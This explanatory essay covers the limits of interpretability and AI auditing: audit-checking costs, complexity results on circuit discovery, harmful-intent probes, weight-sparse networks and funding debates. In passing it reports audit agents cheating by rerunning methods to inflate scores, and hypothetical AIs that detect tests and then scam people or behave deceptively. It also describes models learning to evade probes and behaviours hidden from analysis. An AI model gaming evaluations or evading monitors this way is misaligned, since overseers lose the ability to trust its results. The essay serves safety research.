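Chen and colleagues did not test how results change with the number of agents, so it is unclear when adding more would stop helping. Sharing results seemed to help. In a single trial, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they could read one another's findings and 17.1 percent when they could not. The agents also tended to propose similar methods. For excessive agreement with users, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. More agents would probably have tried many more variations of it, which may raise a score but is less likely to produce a new idea.

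The agents found ways to change the models' behaviour, but they did not have to explain what caused it. Audits are also meant to find faults that are too new or rare for anyone to have written a test, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no way to measure their progress on such faults.

### Checking the results

Automated analysis leaves people with a lot to check. The 11,648 runs in AuditBench produced about 116,000 guesses, which a program could mark because it had the answer key. In a real audit, if a person needed ten minutes to investigate each guess, checking them all would take nearly ten person-years.

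The natural language autoencoder creates a similar problem. It writes about 500 word-pieces for each activation, so describing one activation for every word-piece in a conversation of 10,000 produces about five million word-pieces. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 250 hours to read them.

Checking can also cost far more than the research. The 150 automated methods cost $960 in agent time, or about $6 each. If a researcher spends an hour checking one, the check costs $150.

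Developers therefore have other AI systems do most of the checking. Chen's team required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, and used a second AI system to compare the paper with the code. Another search after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had run the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

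Automatic checks can also be too weak. Chen's team used one to reject methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed the check even though they made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

People can calibrate an automatic judge on a small sample. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 22 audit reports by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with them, and then used it to grade the rest. This saves a lot of labour, but agreement on the reports used to adjust the judge doesn't show how well it grades new ones. Tests written by agents have a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues found that 88 percent of their agent's tests measured what they were supposed to. At that rate, a developer with a thousand tests would have about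 120 bad ones and wouldn't know which.

Some findings are much easier to check than to discover. Once an agent has pointed to the faulty training examples behind the Russian answers, a person can confirm the fault by reading a few of them. Cheap agents are very useful for this kind of work because a person can rule out a wrong lead in a few minutes.

It is harder to check a report that an agent found nothing. On the most difficult group in AuditBench, agents missed the hidden behaviour in about 78 percent of runs. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model of this kind has a hidden behaviour, and that the agent never raises a false alarm. After one clean report, the chance is still

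$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.78}{0.5 \times 0.78 + 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

More clean reports would lower it further only to the extent that the new agents look in places the earlier ones missed.

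## What complexity theory says about unlimited analysis

Auditors can't look everywhere, but a reader with literally unlimited time could. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 word-pieces that reads at most 1,024 of them at once. The number of full-length inputs is

$$50{,}257^{1{,}024} \approx 10^{4{,}814}$$

Shorter inputs add only about one part in 50,000 to this. The number of possible inputs is finite, so a reader with unlimited resources and a table of all the outputs could predict everything the model does and rule out any behaviour not in the table. Taken literally, the claim that nobody could predict such a network "even with unlimited manpower" is false.

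No real workforce could finish the table. If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered all the inputs of up to 23 word-pieces. The claim therefore has to be about feasible effort, and it depends on whether analysts can get the answers they want without the table. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem, and some of its results apply directly to interpretability.

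### Searching for the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for circuits. In the most basic version, an analyst has a network, one input and a size limit, and must either find a set of neurons within the limit that produces the same output without the rest of the network, or establish that there isn't one. The size limit makes this difficult, because without it the whole network would always be a valid answer.

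The obvious method is to try every subset of the parts. A network with only 40 parts has

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

subsets. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all takes about 35 years. Ten more parts multiply this by 1,024, to almost 36,000 years. An organisation with a thousand times as many computers could therefore handle only about ten more parts in the same time. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

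A cleverer method might avoid most of these tests, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here, someone can check a circuit by running it once and comparing the outputs. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems, although nobody has proved it.

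The proof works by disguising a known hard problem as a search for a circuit. The known problem is to find $k$ people in a crowd who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the crowd into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each person. The input neuron activates all of these.
3. One neuron for each pair of people who know each other. It fires only if the neurons for both people are active.
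4. One output neuron, which fires only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ of the pair neurons are active.

Suppose $k$ is 4. The output neuron then needs six active pair neurons. The analyst may keep only twelve neurons, which is just enough for the input, the output, six pair neurons and four person neurons. Four people include six pairs who know each other only if everyone in the group knows everyone else, so anyone who finds the circuit has also found the group. A quick method for finding small circuits in every network would therefore solve the crowd problem quickly, and that problem is NP-hard.

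The network has four layers however large the crowd is, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Under another widely believed conjecture, Adolfi and colleagues show that the explosion in work also can't be confined to the circuit's size, the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs or its largest weight, even if all of these are small at once. If it could be confined to the circuit's size, which may stay small in practice, finding a circuit of 10 neurons among 1,000 might take $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$ steps, or about a million, rather than $1{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{30}$.

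Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general either. No quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or let the analyst choose how close to the smallest size the circuit will be. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of method that may occasionally fail.

These proofs already assume full access to the network, so having that access doesn't change their results. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, argued against the belief that being able to observe and alter everything gives scientists a shortcut. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached a similar conclusion about neural circuits, finding that the difficulty remained even when they assumed there were no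 practical obstacles.

### Questions that are easier to answer

The difficulty depends on what the analyst asks for and on whether the answer must hold for a few known inputs or for every possible input.

| What the analyst wants | For known inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A smallest set of neurons that reproduces the output | Hard, even to approximate | Harder still, even to approximate |
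| A smallest set whose ablation changes the output | Hard, even to approximate | Hard, even to approximate |
| A smallest set that carries a behaviour over when its activations are copied from another input | Hard, even to approximate | Hard, even to approximate |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set | Hard, but feasible for a small set | Hard, but feasible for a small set and few input neurons |
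| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Easy | Unknown |
| A set that reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron known to be essential | Easy | Unknown |

Reproducing the output on every input is harder because even a proposed circuit is difficult to check. It may agree with the network on a million inputs and fail on the next. For known inputs, researchers can translate the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is also NP-hard but has solvers that often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that an efficient translation of this kind probably doesn't exist when the circuit has to work on every input. They think this difference in difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the test data but not elsewhere.

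The last row of the table describes roughly what existing tools find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates part of the slow manual inspection needed to find circuits. ACDC checks a network's components in turn and removes those that make little difference to the behaviour. This is fast, but the remaining circuit may be much larger than necessary.

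A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 copies $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 copy $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs $x_2$.

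| Parts kept | What is true of this circuit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Removing part 1 breaks it, but part 6 is useless |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one part breaks it, but parts 2 and 3 can go together |
| 2, 4 | No part or group of parts can go, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| 1 | No smaller circuit exists |

A program that tries to remove one part at a time would discard part 6 and then stop, because removing any other single part changes the output. It would report a circuit of five parts, although one is enough. An analyst who tried to work out what the other four contribute would be explaining parts that cancel out.

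Stronger guarantees cost more tests. Hadad and colleagues give the growth rates from which these approximate counts follow:

| What the analyst settles for | Tests for 40 parts | Tests for a million parts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part is essential | 6 | 20 |
| Every part is essential on its own | Up to 820 | Up to 500 billion |
| No smaller circuit exists, by trying every subset | 1.1 trillion | $10^{301{,}030}$ |

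Computers can handle the first row at any realistic size, and the second at moderate sizes if each test takes little compute. Most interpretability researchers don't need the smallest possible circuit. Wang and colleagues learned a lot from the 26-head circuit they found in GPT-2 small without showing that it was the smallest that would work.

### Structure in trained networks

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that no quick method solves the problem for every network. A quick method might still work on all the networks that people train. People don't train networks to encode who knows whom in a crowd, and training may favour structures that are easier to analyse.

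*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this case by comparing networks with living things. Cells and brains must have looked hopelessly complicated to early biologists, but evolution works under constraints that produce common patterns, and researchers can learn to recognise them. Networks have constraints too, such as a limited number of weights. The paper concludes that people could fully reverse-engineer networks with about as much effort as biology has required. That would be a huge amount of work, but far less than trying every subset.

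*MechRL* (2026) provides some evidence that circuits share common patterns. It trained an AI agent on twelve behaviours to find circuits by removing connections. The agent then found circuits for other behaviours without a new search for each. If circuits had nothing in common, training on some behaviours should not have helped with others. However, the agent's circuits only had to reproduce the behaviour, so they may not be the smallest possible.

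Other results are less encouraging. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested a model on copying a sequence and varied only how common the words were. The search methods returned circuits with different structures for the same computation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. Redundancy could explain some of this. If a network contains many circuits that do the same job, a search will find one more easily, but the analyst then has several competing explanations. Counting the alternatives is also hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

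Hadad and colleagues take a different approach, which is to ask for a guarantee on a particular network and see whether a computer can deliver it. They join a circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to prove that

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $x$ is a known image and $z$ is any image that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. It covers infinitely many images without listing them, somewhat as the proofs about small networks covered millions of inputs. Standard methods had found circuits by sampling, but those circuits could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

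This worked on image networks that verification researchers commonly use as test cases. Each guarantee covers only images close to known ones, so it would not cover a photograph of something new. Still, these are real guarantees about trained networks, obtained even though the problem is hard in general.

### Rice's theorem

Some critics make the stronger claim that complete understanding is impossible even in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as printing "yes" at some point. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

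Suppose such a procedure could determine whether any program prints "yes". To find out whether some program $P$ ever stops, you could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if $P$ stops, so the procedure could also determine whether $P$ stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

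The critics argue that large neural networks can perform any computation, so no method can guarantee a full account of their future behaviour. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* develops a formal version of this argument for brains and other computing systems. It counts a system as reverse-engineered only if the analyst can supply a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes that would produce it. The paper uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can always supply such a program, even with full knowledge of the system, but it also works through simple systems for which people can.

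The theorem doesn't apply directly to a network with a bounded input. Such a network performs a fixed number of steps and always stops, so the table of $10^{4{,}814}$ entries would answer every question about its outputs. This is true even if the model keeps writing indefinitely, provided it always picks the most likely next word-piece. Each choice then depends only on the last 1,024 word-pieces, so the model must eventually return to a sequence it has already been through and repeat itself from then on. This conclusion doesn't extend to the systems in the formal paper, because they accept inputs of any length and may store values from an infinite set.

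The theorem also concerns procedures that have to work for every program. People regularly prove things about particular programs, and Gross and colleagues did so for particular networks.

The critics have a better case when a model can use tools and an external memory. With unlimited memory, the combined system could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to such systems. Real memories are finite, but so large that this makes little practical difference. In either case, the obstacle for analysts is the amount of computation required. A developer can no more answer a question that needs an impossibly large table than an undecidable one, so the results on circuit discovery are more relevant than Rice's theorem.

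### Predicting a system without running it

In 2022 Peter Park, whose background is in biology and social science, gave a different argument that interpretability has limited value, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if predicting its future state takes at least as much work as letting it run. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without simulating every moment in between. Park thinks ecosystems are irreducible, which would explain why biologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do.

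He expects the interaction between an advanced AI system and its environment to be irreducible too. Even someone who knew everything about the system's internals would have to run it in the exact environment where people will use it to find out what it would do. Simplified models could still make reliable but limited predictions. Park doubted that detailed study of the internals would produce much in the time available, and compared such study with the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain that he considers a failure.

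Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced system's exact behaviour without running it, but replied that some coarse facts might still be easy to extract. Nobody can say which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but it is easy to predict that it will win. Before a similar program had played a game, someone who looked inside it and found that it searches through possible moves and prefers winning positions could guess that it would play well.

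Jenner gave a safety example in which researchers find a computation that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment. When they change its result, the AI starts trying to scam the simulated people it is dealing with. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but noted that irreducibility doesn't rule it out. He also thought running the system was a poor substitute for examining its internal computations, because a deceptive system might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm.

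Physics offers some support for Jenner's point. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks and, even for some irreducible automata, found rules that describe the blocks without tracking each cell. According to *Prediction* (2010), one of these automata was rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can but became relatively simple and predictable when described in blocks.

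However, the researchers could choose a grouping that worked, and a developer has less freedom to choose. An AI system's average behaviour might be easy to predict even if it is hard to predict whether the system will ever sabotage a test. Another commenter objected that the danger in Jenner's example was visible in the AI's internals, whereas some dangers may arise only from an AI's long interaction with the world. Park accepted that researchers might find useful coarse facts, but expected this to be slow and to depend on luck. Neither side had measured how often such facts are available, and this can't be inferred from irreducibility alone.

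### Which goals are affected

These results barely affect the labelling of neurons. A computer can find the neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another by running the network on both lists and comparing the activations, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The hardness results rule out a general method for finding the smallest circuit that explains a single behaviour. Analysts can usually accept a larger circuit, as long as they remember that some of its parts may be unnecessary and that a different circuit may explain the behaviour equally well.

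Predicting behaviour on new inputs is harder because the explanation must hold for inputs the analyst hasn't tested. Park's argument gives reason to doubt exact predictions about a system acting in a complicated world, but much less reason to doubt coarse ones.

The results matter most for ruling a behaviour out, which requires an answer for every input. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, some behaviours can be deliberately hidden so that no efficient analysis can detect them. Hiring more analysts can't change this for an arbitrary network, but developers could try to train networks whose behaviour a verification program can check.

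## How research groups have divided their effort since 2025

A research group has limited staff and computing power. It can use them to train networks that are easier to check, analyse existing networks by hand, build AI systems to do the analysis, monitor models with simple detectors, or test what models do without looking inside them. Since 2025 several groups have changed how they divide their effort, and their reasons help show what the field lacks.

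In theory, a group with a fixed budget has divided its time well when one more month would be worth the same in every activity:

$$V_1'(x_1) = V_2'(x_2) = \dots = V_n'(x_n)$$

Here $x_i$ is the time spent on activity $i$, and $V_i'$ is the value of spending a little more time on it. Nobody can measure these values, but the condition explains why a disappointing record can't settle an argument about funding. The record covers only time already spent, and the next month may be worth more than the past ones because of a new method, or less because the easy results are gone.

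### A simple probe against a large dictionary

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test of whether this work was worthwhile. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features an autoencoder finds, so they reasoned instead that a tool good enough for ambitious goals should already help with some practical task.

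They chose to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak (wording meant to trick a model into complying). The usual detector is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one place in the network:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

A program learns the weights $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. The alternative was a similar sum over only a few sparse autoencoder features. The researchers expected this to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a sum over a few meaningful features would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

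They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. These included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and about 0.999 on the test prompts.

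No single feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction scored less than 0.001 lower on the training data than one trained on the real activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

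The sparse autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One feature separated the two groups of prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed clues like this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, the parallel study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

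In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott cite DeepMind's decision as part of a case against mechanistic interpretability in general. But Smith and colleagues had stopped prioritizing only basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment", and kept the autoencoders as a tool. They planned other interpretability research on how models change during fine-tuning, models trained to deceive, and models that reason before answering. They also said that this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. It mattered because other groups had found similarly poor results when they used the features to steer models or remove knowledge.

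More staff would probably not have made the old programme succeed, because much of the field was working towards the wrong target. Researchers had been improving how well a dictionary reconstructs activations for a given number of active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

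Counting readable features can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most entries in a dictionary detect particular pairs of words, while a small group of unreadable entries reconstructs the activations. If 3,000 of 100,000 entries were unreadable, analysts could correctly label the other 97 percent and learn almost nothing about the activations.

The experiment covered one task in one model, and the researchers concede that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a linear probe. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it is well suited to monitoring a known risk but not to discovering a new one. Smith and colleagues still thought sparse autoencoders were promising for investigating unexplained failures.

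### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In late 2025 Neel Nanda of DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" programme, and Leo Gao of OpenAI for an "ambitious" one. In the DeepMind experiment, a good example of the pragmatic approach, researchers picked a task that matters to people outside the field, compared their method with a well-built simple one, and changed course when the simple one did better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also calls for measurable improvement on useful tasks, but says more ambitious work on sparse autoencoders is reasonable for anyone with a promising direction.

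The ambitious aim is to understand everything a network computes, down to single weights if possible. Smith and colleagues doubt that current sparse autoencoders are close to this, and are unsure whether networks contain one true set of concepts. They argue that an approximate explanation may be enough to debug a failure or detect deception.

Researchers in the pragmatic programme treat time as scarce by favouring tools that help with today's models. The programme can also use more analysts straight away, since they can work on separate tasks. Its weakness is that a useful tool may fail its first practical tests. Smith and colleagues admit that a single success or failure was harder to interpret than they expected, since the task may have suited the tool unusually well or badly. The case for this programme would be much weaker if simple methods kept failing on an important task where a detailed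 account of the mechanism succeeded.

Gao's team assumes that the field lacks methods. The best support for their programme so far is a set of networks they trained to be readable.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and a concept can spread across many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks with very few connections, so that a concept would have fewer to spread over.

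1. They began training a transformer on Python code with all its weights available.
2. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept usually shrank during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ended at about one weight in 1,000.
3. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network had to choose between two ways of continuing some code.
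4. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, while holding every other part at its average activation.

The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and removing only that circuit badly damaged performance.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

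Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The network detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This method can fail on longer text because the average falls as the list grows. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other word-piece counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 word-pieces, a list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a list with two averages 0.2, so the network can distinguish them. After 40 word-pieces, the list with two averages only 0.05, so the network treats it as if it had one.

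Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause this error. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Longer lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism gave the researchers a reason to try long lists, which testing outputs alone would not have given them.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Anthropic's team needed only a few hours for an attribution graph, but a graph explains one prompt, whereas each of these circuits covers a whole task. The other two circuits were less tidy. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this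 circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed its checks, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. The paper also makes the larger claim that most of the weights in these models have explanations, but it includes the zero weights in that count. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9 percent of the weights count as explained before anyone has studied the rest.

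The main drawback of weight-sparse networks is that they need far more computing power, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the strongest models.

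It is worth asking whether a developer could simply hire more analysts instead. Suppose a circuit 16 times as large takes 16 times as long to understand. The 20 tasks would then take 320 working days in an ordinary network instead of 20. At $150 an hour, the 300 extra days would cost

$$300 \times 8 \times \$150 = \$360{,}000$$

If sparse training costs 100 times as much, hiring analysts would be cheaper for any model that normally costs more than about $3,600 to train. The case for sparse training therefore depends on it making the network's parts easier to understand as well as its circuits smaller, so that analysts can finish a task they might never finish in an ordinary network. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary networks already have a clear meaning, that advantage is smaller than it looked in 2025.

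Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to use the method despite its inefficiency. The first is to build a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and look for patterns that may recur in stronger models. The second is to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In one test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse network and translated the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary network much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

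Researchers could limit a sparse network of this kind to a narrow subject, such as deception, to save computing power. It would then explain less, and it would not help with any danger they had not thought to include.

The researchers call their work "a very ambitious bet" in a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the paper, they also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. If circuits in larger sparse models stayed small and kept yielding correct predictions, that would be strong evidence for the programme. Circuits that grew as fast as the models would count against it, although AI agents might still be able to interpret them. Gao and colleagues suspect that agents are limited mainly by a lack of simple parts to work with. If so, research on methods has to come before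 automation.

### Steering what a network learns

Gao's team restricts the form of a network. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes instead to control what a network learns from each training example, an approach the company calls intentional design.

Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and that push usually includes several lessons. Goodfire's illustration is a text in which the writer does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two, the company uses a sparse autoencoder to calculate how strongly the training push affects each feature:

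$$u_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{i,t}\,(\phi_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of word-pieces in the example, $\alpha_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at word-piece $t$, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's pattern. The gradient, $g_t$, is the direction in which changing the activations would alter the error fastest. A large $u_i$, positive or negative, indicates that the example would affect that feature. A person, or an AI system with written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

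Blocking the unwanted part is harder than finding it. If developers delete the pirate direction from each update, the model still learns the habit in another way. A model trained against a probe for bad behaviour may also learn to behave badly in ways the probe doesn't detect. Goodfire reports that it avoided this problem in work on hallucinations (invented facts) by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the result as a reward. According to the company, this reduced hallucinations through billions of word-pieces of training, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Goodfire sells interpretability and these results are its own, so independent replication would be valuable.

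Emergent misalignment is an obvious case for this approach, since a developer would want a model to learn from narrow training data without becoming malicious. But the developer would have to recognise the dangerous change among everything else the model learns from the data, without a known misbehaviour to guide the search. The filter would also miss any change that the dictionary doesn't represent. This is a serious worry because DeepMind's reconstructions lost information about harmful intent.

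Goodfire also discusses how using interpretability in training can conflict with using it to test finished models. If developers train a model until one tool finds nothing wrong, a clean result from that tool is weak evidence that the model is safe. The company suggests using tools that need little compute during training and slower, different ones before release. Suppose two tools each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of faults escape both, but if they miss the same faults, 10 percent do. Goodfire acknowledges that most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts.

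The proposal assumes that methods are scarce, and Goodfire expects to need new ways to interpret weights, long conversations and features whose meaning changes during training. Researchers can measure progress by checking whether training produces the behaviour they asked for. Goodfire concedes that developers could avoid the pirate problem by writing arithmetic examples without pirate talk, so researchers still have to show that the method helps where simpler remedies, such as better data, would not be enough.

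### Whether to spend more

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei asked for many more interpretability researchers and encouraged academics, neuroscientists and rival companies to join the work. He described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that it would become a dependable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years.

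Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Five to ten years from his essay is 2030 to 2035. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of it for interpretability. A two-year delay from 2027 would last only until 2029. Researchers would then have about four years to make five to ten years of progress, so they would have to work 1.25 to 2.5 times as fast.

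Amodei's argument assumes that time is the scarcest resource and that more people can save some of it. That is plausible for work that many teams can do in parallel, and Amodei says recent results on circuits had opened up many such directions. It is less plausible if everyone is waiting for the same new idea. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. Labour and computing power could close much of that gap, but DeepMind's results a month earlier had raised doubts about how useful the features would be.

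A clear test would be whether groups that double their staff find more faults in real models before release. The record so far is mixed. New tools have helped with audits, but Anthropic's audits gave no warning of serious misbehaviour in its 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the next month that the field had spent more than a decade and millions of dollars for returns that were "roughly nonexistent". They go through a series of disappointments:

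- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, barely changed in one study when researchers randomised some of the network's layers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different collection of text.
- The circuit study of Chinchilla took months and produced only a partial explanation.

They also argue that full explanations may be unusable. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. They suggest that if a paragraph could explain the model, developers could probably have built something much simpler.

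However, limiting an explanation to one paragraph is too strict for a team. A gigabyte of explanation in plain text would be a thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 11,000 hours, or between five and six person-years. A group could divide the reading if the network were modular enough.

Their point about rare cases is harder to answer, because any summary leaves out details, and many of the dangers are in unusual situations that it is likely to omit. But the same problem applies to the top-down approach they prefer. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. A pattern that fits most examples of honesty can also miss the exceptions.

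Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field is using the wrong method, so they want it to have fewer resources. DeepMind's experiment partly supports them, because its linear probe, like the top-down methods they prefer, looks for a pattern across many neurons without explaining how the network computes it. Their view would be weaker if a detailed account of a mechanism let researchers predict and prevent a dangerous failure that top-down methods had missed. Gao's bracket circuit is an example of this kind of account, but the failure was harmless and the model was small. The field's poor record also doesn't establish what a larger effort on newer methods would achieve, because very few people have worked in the field.

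In August 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answered several objections to the field. Potts thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also argues that analyzing networks has improved AI. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of examining image networks to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer.

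These examples mostly concern making AI more capable, and Potts concedes that he has no comparable success in safety. He discusses a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily. People noticed the fault in its behaviour, traced it through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuits or features to find or fix it.

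He then says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such testing to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. He thinks safety will then depend on better methods and theory.

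This division of effort is sensible when nobody knows how soon the new methods will arrive. The share that should go to long-term work depends on whether examining a network's internals can warn of faults that behavioural tests miss. OpenAI's toxic persona feature provided such a warning in controlled experiments. A similar warning about a model close to release, followed by a confirmed fault, would be the success that Potts was looking for. If interpretability kept missing faults that ordinary testers found, he would have less reason to invest in it.

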